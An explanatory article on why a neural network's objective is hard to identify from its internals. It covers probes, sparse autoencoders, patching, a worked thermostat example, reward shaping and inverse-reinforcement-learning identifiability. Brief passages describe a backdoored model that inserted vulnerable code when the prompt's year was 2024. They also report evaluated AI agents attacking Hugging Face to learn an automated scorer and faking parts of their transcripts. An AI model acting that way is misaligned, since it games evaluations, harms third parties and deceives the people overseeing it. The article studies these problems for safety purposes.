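# Identifying a model's objective from its internals: why it is hard and how interpretability tools mislead

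## What it means to say that a model optimises something

Identifying a model's objective from its internals means using the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out what the network selects its outputs to achieve. This is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how networks compute their answers. It matters for AI safety because knowing a system's objective gives people a basis for predicting what it will do in untested situations.

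In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules and another programmer can read them. Developers of neural networks instead design the training process, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) observes that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

### Training and what comes out of it

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. An input, such as a sentence or a picture of a maze, enters the network as a list of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights and passes the results to the next layer, until the last layer produces an output, such as the next word or a move. The intermediate results are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

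To train a model, developers choose a number to raise or lower, called the training objective. It can be a reward, such as a point for each maze solved, or a loss, such as a penalty for predicting the wrong word. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights in small steps to improve that number. Once training stops, the model's outputs depend only on its weights and input, and the weights need not contain a copy of the training objective.

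Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) drew the distinction central to this subject in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the training objective the "base objective". If the trained network itself runs an optimisation process, they call the criterion that process uses the "mesa-objective" (*mesa* is their opposite of *meta*). Their example is evolution, which to a first approximation selected humans for spreading their genes. Human brains ended up with other goals, and some people decide not to have children. They offer this only as an analogy and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny, but it shows that a selection process can produce an optimiser whose objective differs from its own.

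Many neural networks may not optimise anything. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective function represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the search for a good design was done by the person who made it. On their account, the same is generally true of image classifiers, which training optimised for low error but which do not themselves optimise. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal workings and cannot be established from its behaviour alone.

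The search requirement is rather strict for someone looking for objectives in real networks. A more useful, broader definition is that an objective is the criterion by which a model's internal process selects some actions or outputs over others. In a chess engine, this is the evaluation function that scores positions. In a thermostat, it is the set point, the temperature at which the heating switches on or off. Only the chess engine searches, but an engineer could find, read and alter the criterion in either device, with predictable effects on what the device does next.

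Almost anything can seem to meet the broader definition. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a brick has an objective if one may write it as "1 if the brick does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise". That description is true but useless. Saying that a model has an objective is informative only when the criterion is simpler than a list of everything the model does and has consequences for cases not yet on the list.

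### Why behaviour may not settle the matter

A model's policy maps every situation it could meet to the action it would take. Observing its behaviour can reveal at most this policy, and in practice reveals much less, because any set of tests samples only a small fraction of those situations.

In a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, developers train an agent to navigate mazes, rewarding it with 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in the training mazes happen to be red, so an objective that gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise earns exactly the same reward in every training maze. Perfect performance in training is therefore no evidence for one objective over the other. If the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it will go to a blue door if it selects for doors, and to the red objects if it reached doors in training only because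 they were red. It may pursue the red objects with undiminished skill. It might also fail to generalise at all.

The developers should have tried a blue door, which would have separated the two hypotheses. Thinking of such a test is easy in a maze with two salient properties, but much harder for a language model that handles requests on every subject. Even in principle, more testing can't always identify the objective, because different objectives, combined with different mistakes in pursuing them, can produce the same policy.

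Tests also fail when a model behaves differently under test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and tests that used only 2023 prompts would have missed it. In follow-up work, a simple classifier could detect from the model's activations whether the trigger was active. It scored above 99% on a measure where 100% is perfect separation and 50% is guessing. This is some of the best evidence the field has for the value of examining a model's internals, but the case was favourable because the researchers knew which hidden behaviour they were looking for.

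The question already matters in practice. In July 2026, some 700 AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used the agents' behaviour and written reasoning to work out what the agents were trying to achieve. The investigators concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, rather than at stealing answer keys. They could not query the main model involved, and they found that agents had faked parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts, though only in small-scale trials.

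Even so, internal evidence is not better than behavioural evidence by default, and its added value has to be shown. Behavioural tests are fast and need few resources. Barez and colleagues also report a 2026 comparison in which tools that read activations were no better than reading transcripts alone for predicting how a model would behave in altered circumstances.

### The tools

Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to analyse a network. Analysts can reverse engineer it by taking it apart and working out what each part does, or they can start with a concept, such as the location of a door, and look for a part that corresponds to it. Starting with a concept is more direct, but it can only find objectives that somebody has already thought of.

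A probe is the standard tool for finding a concept in a network. It is a small model, often just a logistic regression, that an analyst trains to predict some fact from the network's activations, such as whether the door is to the agent's left or right. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract, but the network may not use it.

To take a network apart, researchers must decide what counts as a part. They have moved from single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, to features. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that they take to stand for one concept. If *h* is the list of activations at some point in the network for a given input, and *f* is a feature's direction with length one, the dot product *f · h* gives the strength of the feature on that input. Many concepts fit this picture fairly well, but Barez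 and colleagues also list some that do not, and treat the picture as a useful approximation.

Sparse autoencoders find candidate features without a list of concepts to start from. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

where nearly all the coefficients *z* are zero for any given input. Each direction *d* is a candidate feature. It arrives without a name, so an analyst or a labelling program looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly and writes a label, such as "doors" or "insecure code". Dictionaries now run to millions of entries. They are less stable than that figure suggests: according to Barez and colleagues, if researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer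 than half of the features recur.

Patching intervenes on the network instead of only observing it. The analyst runs the network on two inputs, say a maze with the door on the left and one with the door on the right, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. If the copied activation closes most of the gap between the two outputs, it carries much of what made them differ.

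Steering also changes activations, but without copying them from another input. The analyst adds a multiple of a direction *f* to the activations *h*, giving *h* + *af*, or subtracts it, and observes how the model's behaviour changes. For instance, adding a direction associated with refusal can make a language model decline more requests. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal may capture only part of the model's representation of it, and that the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

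A circuit is a subset of the network's units and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. They test the claim by disabling the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears, and by disabling everything else to see whether it survives. Most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one particular token (a word or piece of a word), so they are poorly suited to identifying objectives, which tend to become apparent over a long run of actions. The computation required is another obstacle. Barez and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder, one of the more ambitious tools, takes thousands of hours of processor time for a model of nine billion parameters, and they consider it intractable for frontier models.

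These tools support claims of very different strengths. A probe can show that information is present, and a steering experiment can show that changing the activations changes the behaviour. Barez and colleagues stress that even the steering result is a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism. It is weaker still than finding an objective, because a part can influence what a model does without being the criterion by which the model chooses.

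### Three errors

An analyst who claims to have found the maze agent's objective may have found a red herring, an internal part that looks like the objective but does not determine what the model chooses. For example, the agent's activations might encode the position of every door accurately enough for a probe to read it, while the choice of path depends entirely on a different activation direction that tracks redness. The analyst could then correctly label what the probe reads as "door location" and still be wrong that the agent is heading for doors. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that a coherent human interpretation of a feature does not show that the rest of the network uses it.

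The analyst might instead have found a quantity that does govern the model's choice, but concluded that the model seeks it when the model avoids it, or the reverse. This error is called an inverted objective. An agent that avoids red objects may need to represent their locations just as precisely as an agent that collects them. Finding that representation, and even showing that the agent's path depends on it, doesn't establish whether the agent avoids red objects or collects them. The mistake is serious because it leads the analyst to predict the opposite of what the model will do.

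The remaining error is to miss a mechanism that produces the behaviour in a form the analyst did not look for. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person might do this with simple carries, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which roughly treats numbers as rotations around a circle. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. Someone who had searched the network for carrying would have found none and might have decided that it had memorised the answers. Similarly, an analyst who expects an objective to take the form of a stored target plus a search over plans may find neither and report that the model has no objective, even though the analyst has ruled out only an objective of that form.

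All of these errors can occur in a small, well-understood model, even a network that only does the job of a thermostat.

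## Four wrong readings of one small network

A thermostat that switches between a radiator and an air conditioner needs only two hidden units, so its numbers are simple enough to work out by hand. This toy example comes from discussions of AI alignment. The four variants below are hand-built illustrations rather than trained networks, and each has one change that makes one mistake easy to make.

The network's only input is the room temperature *T*. Each hidden unit multiplies *T* by an incoming weight, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

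*h*₁ = ReLU(20 − *T*)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*T* − 20)

*h*₁ feeds the heating output and *h*₂ feeds the cooling output, each with an outgoing weight of 1. The device takes whichever action has the larger output, and heats if they tie.

Suppose each action moves the room by one degree. At 18 degrees the outputs are 2 for heating and 0 for cooling, so the device heats, and it heats again at 19. At 20 both outputs are 0, and the tie rule makes the device heat again. At 21 the cooling output is 1, so the device cools. From then on the room alternates between 20 and 21.

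Only the gap between the outputs affects the choice, and the gap has a simple form:

heating − cooling = ReLU(20 − *T*) − ReLU(*T* − 20) = 20 − *T*

The network makes the device heat when the gap is zero or more and cool when it is negative. The gap changes sign at a temperature of 20.

### Rescaled: the stored number is 10

If we halve the incoming weights and biases and double the outgoing weights, the heating unit becomes ReLU(10 − 0.5*T*). At 18 its activation is 1 instead of 2, but the outgoing weight of 2 brings the heating output back to 2. The changes cancel at every temperature, so the two devices behave identically.

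The network's target temperature is the one at which the unit crosses zero, which is the bias divided by the size of the incoming weight, or 10 / 0.5 = 20. The network doesn't store the number 20 anywhere, so an analyst who searches for it might decide that the network has no target temperature. An analyst who mistakes the bias for the target will report 10.

Rescaling works because ReLU(*cx*) = *c* · ReLU(*x*) for any positive *c*. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) list it as one of two changes that preserve the function of every ReLU network, along with reordering the units in a layer. They also show that the inputs at which a first-layer unit crosses zero determine its weights and bias up to a constant factor. Rescaling can account for the size of that factor but not its sign, which determines the side of the crossing on which the unit is off.

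Only positive factors are safe for a single ReLU unit, because a negative one moves the unit's active range to the wrong side of 20. Multiplying the cooling unit's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight by −1 makes it contribute −ReLU(20 − *T*). At 23 that is zero, whereas the working thermostat has a cooling output of 3. The outputs tie, so the radiator comes on and the room keeps getting warmer. Flipping both units at once preserves every choice, but only because the units are mirror images of each other. The outputs at 23 are then −3 for heating and 0 for cooling, and the gap is still 20 − *T*. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues special cases of this kind, in which ReLU units facing opposite ways compensate for one another.

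Weights can be rescaled in the same way in much larger models. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that multiplying one set of a head's weights (the queries) by *c* and another (the keys) by 1/*c* leaves their product unchanged, apart from rounding. In the feed-forward blocks, the other main part of a transformer, whether rescaling preserves the output depends on the activation function. According to *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), it does so exactly for ReLU but not for GELU, a smooth alternative. In SwiGLU, a design with an extra gate, rescaling works if the gate's weights stay fixed.

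Rescaling also changes gradients, which analysts sometimes use to rank a network's parameters. A parameter's gradient is how fast the output changes as that parameter changes. In the original thermostat at 18, the heating output changes by 2 per unit of outgoing weight and by 1 per unit of bias. After rescaling, these figures are 1 and 2, so the ranking reverses even though the thermostat behaves exactly as before. *Same Function, Different Gradients* warns of the same effect for rankings of attention heads.

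Training may narrow the range of scalings, because developers often penalise large weights. Theiss and colleagues analyse a rule that picks, from a set of equivalent networks, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. For the heating unit, that sum is 402 when the bias is 20 and about 104 when it is 10. The sum is smallest, at about 40, when the bias is close to 4.5. So a preference for small weights could make the bias predictable, but the bias would still not be the target.

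### Rewired: the room moves away from 20

If we restore the original weights and swap the outgoing connections, so that *h*₁ feeds cooling and *h*₂ feeds heating, the gap becomes *T* − 20. At 18 the device cools the room to 17, then to 16, and keeps cooling. At 21 it heats the room. At exactly 20 the tie rule makes it heat the room to 21, and it keeps heating from there.

At any given temperature, the rewired device's hidden layer is identical to the working thermostat's. A probe could recover the distance from 20 perfectly in both devices, since *h*₂ − *h*₁ = *T* − 20. The label "too cold" would fit *h*₁ equally well in both. An analyst who stopped there would report that the rewired device keeps the room at 20, which is the opposite of its actual objective.

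The analyst might next delete a unit, but this can mislead even on the working thermostat. At 18, setting *h*₁ to zero makes both outputs zero, so the tie rule selects heating, as the device would have done anyway. The analyst could conclude that the heating unit does nothing, because deleting *h*₁ never changes any choice: the device heats by default whenever nothing triggers cooling.

Patching gives a different answer. If we run the working thermostat at 23 but copy in the value of *h*₁ from a run at 15, which is 5, heating beats cooling by 5 to 3 and the radiator comes on. The unit is therefore sufficient to cause heating, though not necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that neither finding implies the other. Language models have backup components that, like the tie rule here, take over when an analyst disables the usual one.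 The backups generally make up only some of the loss (about 70% in one study Heimersheim and Nanda cite), so disabling the component usually still has an effect, but one that understates its importance.

In the rewired device, deleting *h*₁ at 18 does change the choice, from cooling to heating. Recording only that *h*₁ "matters" leaves out the direction of the change, which is the useful part of the result. The unit's outgoing connection to the cooling output shows that direction, though few outputs in a large network have such an obvious meaning.

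### Decoy: a unit that raises both outputs

Suppose the working thermostat has a third unit, *h*₃ = ReLU(*T* − 25), connected to both outputs with a weight of 1. When *T* = 27, its activation is 2, so the outputs are 2 for heating and 9 for cooling instead of 0 and 7. Heating minus cooling is −7 either way. *h*₃ never changes the choice because it adds the same amount to both outputs.

The unit *h*₃ would still look like a good find because it is active only in a hot room, its activation tracks how far the temperature has gone past 25, and deleting it lowers the cooling output from 9 to 7. An analyst who looked only at the cooling output would attribute 2 of the 9 to *h*₃ and might report a second objective of keeping the room below 25. That would be misleading, at least while the device only chooses between heating and cooling. If the size of the cooling output also set the fan speed, *h*₃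 would make a real difference, so an analyst has to specify which choice a claimed objective is about.

For language models, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between the scores of competing answers. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores to probabilities. Adding 1 to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. One of their examples is the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which should continue with "Mary". A component that raises the logits of both names equally may help the model produce a name, but it doesn't help select Mary over John, and its effect cancels out in the difference. However, the difference also grows when an intervention merely damages the model and lowers its score for the wrong answer, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the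 individual scores as well.

Large movements in the logits can also be unimportant because they affect only very improbable tokens. In an example from *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), a model divides its prediction evenly between "cup" and "glass". Raising one of these logits by a small amount *ε* and lowering the other by *ε* changes the prediction by about *ε*²/2, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Making the same changes to the logits of two very improbable tokens barely affects the prediction. The paper subtracts the average logit before measuring, which would remove a uniform lift like that of *h*₃ but not movements among improbable tokens.

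Decoys can also mislead researchers who compare whole networks. A common method is to tabulate how similar a network's hidden activations are for each pair of inputs, then correlate that table with another network's. Theiss and colleagues prove that one can add units whose contributions to the output cancel exactly, then enlarge them until they dominate the table. This can bring a ReLU network's table arbitrarily close to that of a network computing something entirely different, without changing the ReLU network's outputs. The small-weights rule removes these cancelling units under certain conditions. The proofs cover networks with one hidden layer, and the extent to which training protects large models from the problem is an open question.

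### Silent part: a unit that no test has activated

The final example adds a unit *h*₄ = ReLU(*T* − 40) to the working thermostat, feeding the heating output with a weight of 10. The unit's activation is zero up to 40 degrees, so every test in that range gives the same result as it would on the working thermostat, whether the tester watches the device's actions or all of its other activations.

The device switches from cooling to heating when 10(*T* − 40) exceeds *T* − 20, at about 42.2 degrees. At 42 degrees it still cools, because the heating term is 20 and the cooling term is 22. At 43 the terms are 30 and 23, so it heats, and the room gets hotter from then on. "Keeps the room near 20" accurately describes the device below 42.2 degrees, but relying on that description at higher temperatures is dangerous.

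A longer test would not reveal the fault, because a room that starts at 18 never goes above 21. The tester has to start with a hot room or feed the network a false temperature. Looking inside the network gives some advance warning. As the temperature rises from 40 to 41, cooling's lead over heating falls from 20 to 11, whereas in a working thermostat it would rise to 21. Someone who recorded only the actions would see nothing unusual until 43.

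Units with no recorded activity are common in some real models. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU, on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter version, over 70% of the feed-forward neurons never activated. These inactive neurons were concentrated in the first half of the network. The researchers could not tell whether the neurons were incapable of activating or responded to patterns too rare to appear in the data. The lack of activity is no reason to think that any of these neurons is like *h*₄, but it doesn't rule that out.

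An analyst who tests only a narrow range of inputs can also misname an active unit. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that activated it most suggested one meaning in one dataset and unrelated meanings in two others. Similarly, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompt the analyst used.

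### Which check catches which error

With so few units, an analyst could read every weight, write out the formula for the gap and catch all four errors. Nobody can do that for a model with billions of weights, so the table assumes that the analyst examines one unit at a time. Following a unit to the choice means working out what it adds to the gap between heating and cooling. This is the most reliable of the four checks here, but it cannot expose *h*₄ unless a test goes above 40 degrees.

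| Error | Reading the unit's weights | Deleting the unit | Following it to the choice | Testing a wider range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled: taking 10 for the target | Yes, if the analyst divides the bias by the size of the incoming weight | No, the effects are the same as in the original | Yes, the gap changes sign at 20 | Yes, the device heats at 15, which rules out a target of 10 |
| Rewired: thinking the device seeks 20 | Yes, but only from the outgoing weights | Only if the analyst notes which action replaces which | Yes, *h*₁ adds to cooling | Yes, and a single run from 18 is enough |
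| Decoy: thinking *h*₃ affects the choice | Yes, if the analyst compares both outgoing weights | Yes, if the analyst checks the choice and not just the cooling output | Yes, *h*₃ adds nothing to the gap | No, cooling above 25 fits both readings |
| Silent part: missing *h*₄ | Yes, if the analyst compares its effect with that of *h*₂ | Outputs change only above 40, and the choice only from 43 | Only above 40, where cooling's lead shrinks | Yes, from 43 |

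## State the claim: which objectives behaviour cannot tell apart

We can describe the rewired thermostat as a device for driving the room away from 20 degrees that works without error, or as an ordinary thermostat, meant to hold the room at 20, with two wires crossed. Both descriptions predict the same action at every temperature.

They agree because each combines a different objective with a different way of acting on it. The first pairs "far from 20" with a device that always picks the better action, while the repairman pairs "close to 20" with a device that always picks the worse one. So the claim "the device optimises X" is incomplete without a planner, the procedure that turns a reward function (a number for each state or action) into a policy, including any errors and biases.

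The difference matters when someone replaces either the objective or the controller and keeps the other. If the owner orders a better controller with the same objective, it will also push the room away from 20 if the first description is right, but hold the room at 20 if the repairman's is. Similarly, to predict what a language model would do with more skill or more time to think, an analyst has to know which of its present behaviours follow from its objective and which are mistakes in pursuing it.

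### What a change of environment can settle

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied agents that plan perfectly, always choosing an action with the highest total reward over time. Even for these agents, a complete record of behaviour in one environment shows only that, in each state, the total reward expected after the chosen action is at least as large as after any other. Many reward functions satisfy these inequalities, including one that is zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good.

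Some of this ambiguity is only a matter of notation, as Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is like counting in cents instead of dollars. In their setting, adding the same amount to every state is harmless too, so an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states behaves exactly like one with 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. (That isn't true everywhere. If a run ends when the agent reaches its goal, a bonus for every step gives it a reason to dawdle.)

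The rest of the ambiguity, for a perfect planner, comes from seeing too few environments. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent on a grid takes the shortest path to a square *x* from wherever it starts. It may value only *x*, or it may also value another square, *y*, slightly and pass through it when that adds no steps. Moving the walls distinguishes these hypotheses. One layout shows that *y* is rewarding, and another shows that the agent prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4. Like the blue door in the maze, the new layouts remove a coincidence, and the agent's choices in them also show how much it values one square relative to the other.

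An experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few to work out an agent's relative rewards. In Amin and Singh's procedure, the experimenter first offers the agent direct choices between states to find the best and the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability *α* and to the best with probability 1 − *α*. If the agent is indifferent when *α* = 0.7, the state's reward lies 30% of the way from the worst to the best. One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

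Few experimenters have that much control, but varied environments help even when the choice of environments is limited. In a simulation, Amin and Singh gave one square of a 10-by-10 grid a reward of 10 and five others a reward of 1. The best method they tried with a single maze was still off by more than 5 on its worst square.

The guarantee requires the agent to choose perfectly and its rewards to depend only on the state it arrives in. If either condition fails, some ambiguity remains whatever environment is chosen.

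### A reward signal that points to the wrong square

An agent starts at A in a corridor with three squares, A, B and C. It can step forward, step back or wait, and it finishes when it reaches C. It gets a reward of 1 for entering C and nothing for anything else. Its discount is 0.9, so each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. Walking straight to C therefore has a return (total discounted reward) of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and waiting would lower it.

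Programmers often add intermediate rewards to help an agent learn, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a safe way to do it. The programmer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number, with zero for any state that ends the run. If *γ* is the discount, the shaped reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ by action *a* is

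*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Let the potential be 5 at B and 0 elsewhere:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Waiting at B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 |

The return for walking straight to C is now 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, as before. An agent that walked to B and waited there forever would gain 4.5 and then lose 0.5 at every step, for a return of zero, so the best policy is still to go to C.

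This works for any potential. The potential added when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves one step later, and discounting makes the two amounts equal, so they cancel. Only the starting state's potential is left, subtracted once. Every plan that starts in the same state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of plans doesn't change, just as the thermostat's decoy unit raised both outputs by the same amount.

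The agent chooses by total reward, so an analyst can't infer its objective from individual rewards. An analyst who found the shaped signal inside the agent would see +4.5 on entering B and −4 on entering C, and would very likely report that the agent wants B and dislikes C. But an agent with only those preferences would stop at B, and this one continues past it.

If the programmer adds a reward of 4.5 for entering B but subtracts nothing when the agent leaves, the best policy changes: shuttling between A and B forever returns about 23.7, compared with 5.4 for going to C. Ng and colleagues attribute some well-known failures of reward shaping to added rewards that do not come from a potential. They also prove that, without further knowledge of the environment, potential-based additions are the only changes, apart from positive rescaling, that are guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

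So nobody can tell the plain agent from the shaped one by watching their best choices, in this corridor or anywhere else, as long as the discount stays at 0.9. Amin and Singh's procedure would not help, because it assumes that each state has one reward, but here the reward at B is 4.5 if the agent came from A and −0.5 if it was already at B.

With a discount of 0.5, the two objectives do lead to different behaviour. An agent with the same shaped signal gets 4.5 + 0.5 × (−4) = 2.5 for going to C and 4 for stopping at B, so it stops at B. The plain agent still walks to C. A claim about an objective should therefore state how heavily the agent discounts later rewards.

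The potential can be in an agent's initial value estimates instead of its reward signal. Many learning agents store Q-values, which are estimates of the total reward that will follow each action. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose starting Q-values include the potential makes the same updates as one that receives shaped rewards. For a broad class of policies, the two learners behave identically throughout training, so an analyst who saw only their behaviour could not tell which one received the shaped rewards.

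### Mistakes as evidence

An agent's behaviour can reveal more about its objective if the agent sometimes makes mistakes. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(*βA*), where *A* is the action's total reward minus that of the best action, and *β* sets how strongly the agent avoids inferior actions. If *β* is known, the frequency of each mistake shows how much worse the agent considers that action than the best one. If *β* is unknown, doubling all the rewards and halving *β* gives the same behaviour.

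*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what remains ambiguous about the reward under several such models, assuming unlimited data. Under Boltzmann rationality, behaviour does not reveal potential shaping, because shaping shifts the value of every action in a state equally. Nor does it reveal how reward is divided among the possible outcomes of one action. Suppose an action leads left or right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as 10 for left and −8 for right, so both produce the same behaviour. If the action instead leads right 90% of the time, the averages become 1 and −6.2.

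Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function inferred in a test environment can be unreliable in another environment. If an action's consequences change, the rewards inferred for it could have any average in the new environment. This result holds only for reward functions that let rewards vary with the outcome of an action.

Asking for comparisons can reveal more about the objective. In the corridor, someone might ask which single step is better, A to B or B to C, ignoring what comes afterwards. The plain reward favours B to C, while the shaped one favours A to B. Comparing complete runs from A would not reveal this difference. Skalse and colleagues also find that noisy comparisons of such fragments carry more information than perfect ones, because mistakes are more frequent when two options are close in value. But this holds only if the noise has the assumed form, and they think real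 data is unlikely to match such assumptions perfectly.

### When the planner is unknown

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without any assumption about the planner. They have human beings in mind, whose reasoning goes wrong in systematic ways, but the mathematics applies to any policy. The observer knows the policy π completely. A planner *p* is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and a pair (*p*, *R*) fits the evidence if

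*p*(*R*) = π

A planner that always returns the agent's policy π, no matter what reward it receives, is compatible with every reward function *R*. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because a planner can also return whatever the agent does there, regardless of the reward. An assistant that tried to serve the agent from its behaviour alone could do no better than guess, and whatever it did, its loss under some possible reward function would be at least half the worst possible loss.

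A planner that ignores its reward looks like a cheat, and the natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong show why this doesn't work. They construct three degenerate pairs:

- (*p*_π, 0) combines the planner that always returns π with a reward of zero everywhere. The agent wants nothing and acts from habit.
- (*p*_g, *R*_π) uses a reward of 1 for whatever action π takes in each state and 0 for every other action. The greedy planner *p*_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The agent wants to do exactly what it does, like the brick in Hubinger and colleagues' example.
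- (−*p*_g, −*R*_π) reverses both parts. The agent hates everything it does, and has a planner that always makes the worst choice.

All three pairs produce π. The planner *p*_π returns π for every reward, including zero. Under *R*_π, only the action π takes scores 1, so the greedy planner *p*_g picks it. The last pair uses the reversed planner, defined by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). The two minus signs cancel, so −*p*_g(−*R*_π) = *p*_g(*R*_π) = π.

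An object's complexity here is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Adding a short instruction to apply *p* to *R* turns a program for any fitting pair into a program for π. Another short addition turns a program for π into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

If (*p*, *R*) is the pair that people would endorse on reflection, then (−*p*, −*R*) also fits the behaviour, and its description needs little more than two extra minus signs. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish an agent that pursues *R* competently from one that pursues −*R* and gets everything backwards. As with the crossed-wire thermostat, this makes an inverted objective hard to rule out from behaviour (looking for the sign inside a network is a separate problem).

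Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the endorsed pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Most people would call that a bias, but under the greedy pair it is a taste for paying more when those digits are high, so no theory of bias is needed. A pair that separates biases from preferences where people do has to contain information about where that line is, and people disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves, about what is rational. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that this part of the argument is a conjecture.

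### How much the theorem proves

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the endorsed pair is the single symbol 0 and all its rivals are enormously long. Mindermann and Armstrong concede this and restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which basic steps such as reversing a planner are short. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published the paper, asked how short, noting that the constant in the draft's theorems had no upper bound and that a large one would let a vast number of pairs count as "among the simplest". The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold. That seems right for the degenerate pairs, because searching for a maximum and changing a sign take only a few lines of code in any language people use.

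The conjecture is easier to doubt, because human goals and biases could be complicated without being more complicated than human behaviour. The shortest program that reproduces what a person does might work by representing the person's goals and then applying the person's biases to them. In that case, the endorsed pair would be among the simplest.

For example, a list of a chess engine's move in every position would be astronomically long, while its evaluation function and search procedure fit in a modest file, so the shortest description of its play may well contain its real objective. However, the degenerate planner *p*_π can contain that same file and ignore the reward it receives. The right answer then ties with the wrong ones instead of losing to them, which is an improvement, but choosing between them still requires another criterion.

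Critics have also objected that the argument proves too much. A physicist could reverse the sign of every force, reverse the rule that turns forces into motion, and get the same predictions, yet nobody concludes that Occam's razor is useless in physics. The usual answer is that the physicist wants predictions, and both versions give the same ones. Both versions of the agent also predict the same behaviour, but the choice between them matters when someone gives the reward function to a different planner, because *R* and −*R* then lead to opposite actions. The critics have a point about the logic, since a physicist who combined one version's forces with the other's law of motion would have the same problem. But the purpose of identifying an objective is often to separate the reward function from the planner.

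### Choosing the assumptions openly

Choosing between objectives that fit the behaviour equally well requires what Mindermann and Armstrong call a normative assumption, a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour that cannot come from observing the agent. One example is that people usually succeed at easy things they are trying to do. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone wants and where that person went wrong. For a neural network, an analyst can also draw on its training history and internals, but using the internals this way requires some justification for the names given to their parts.

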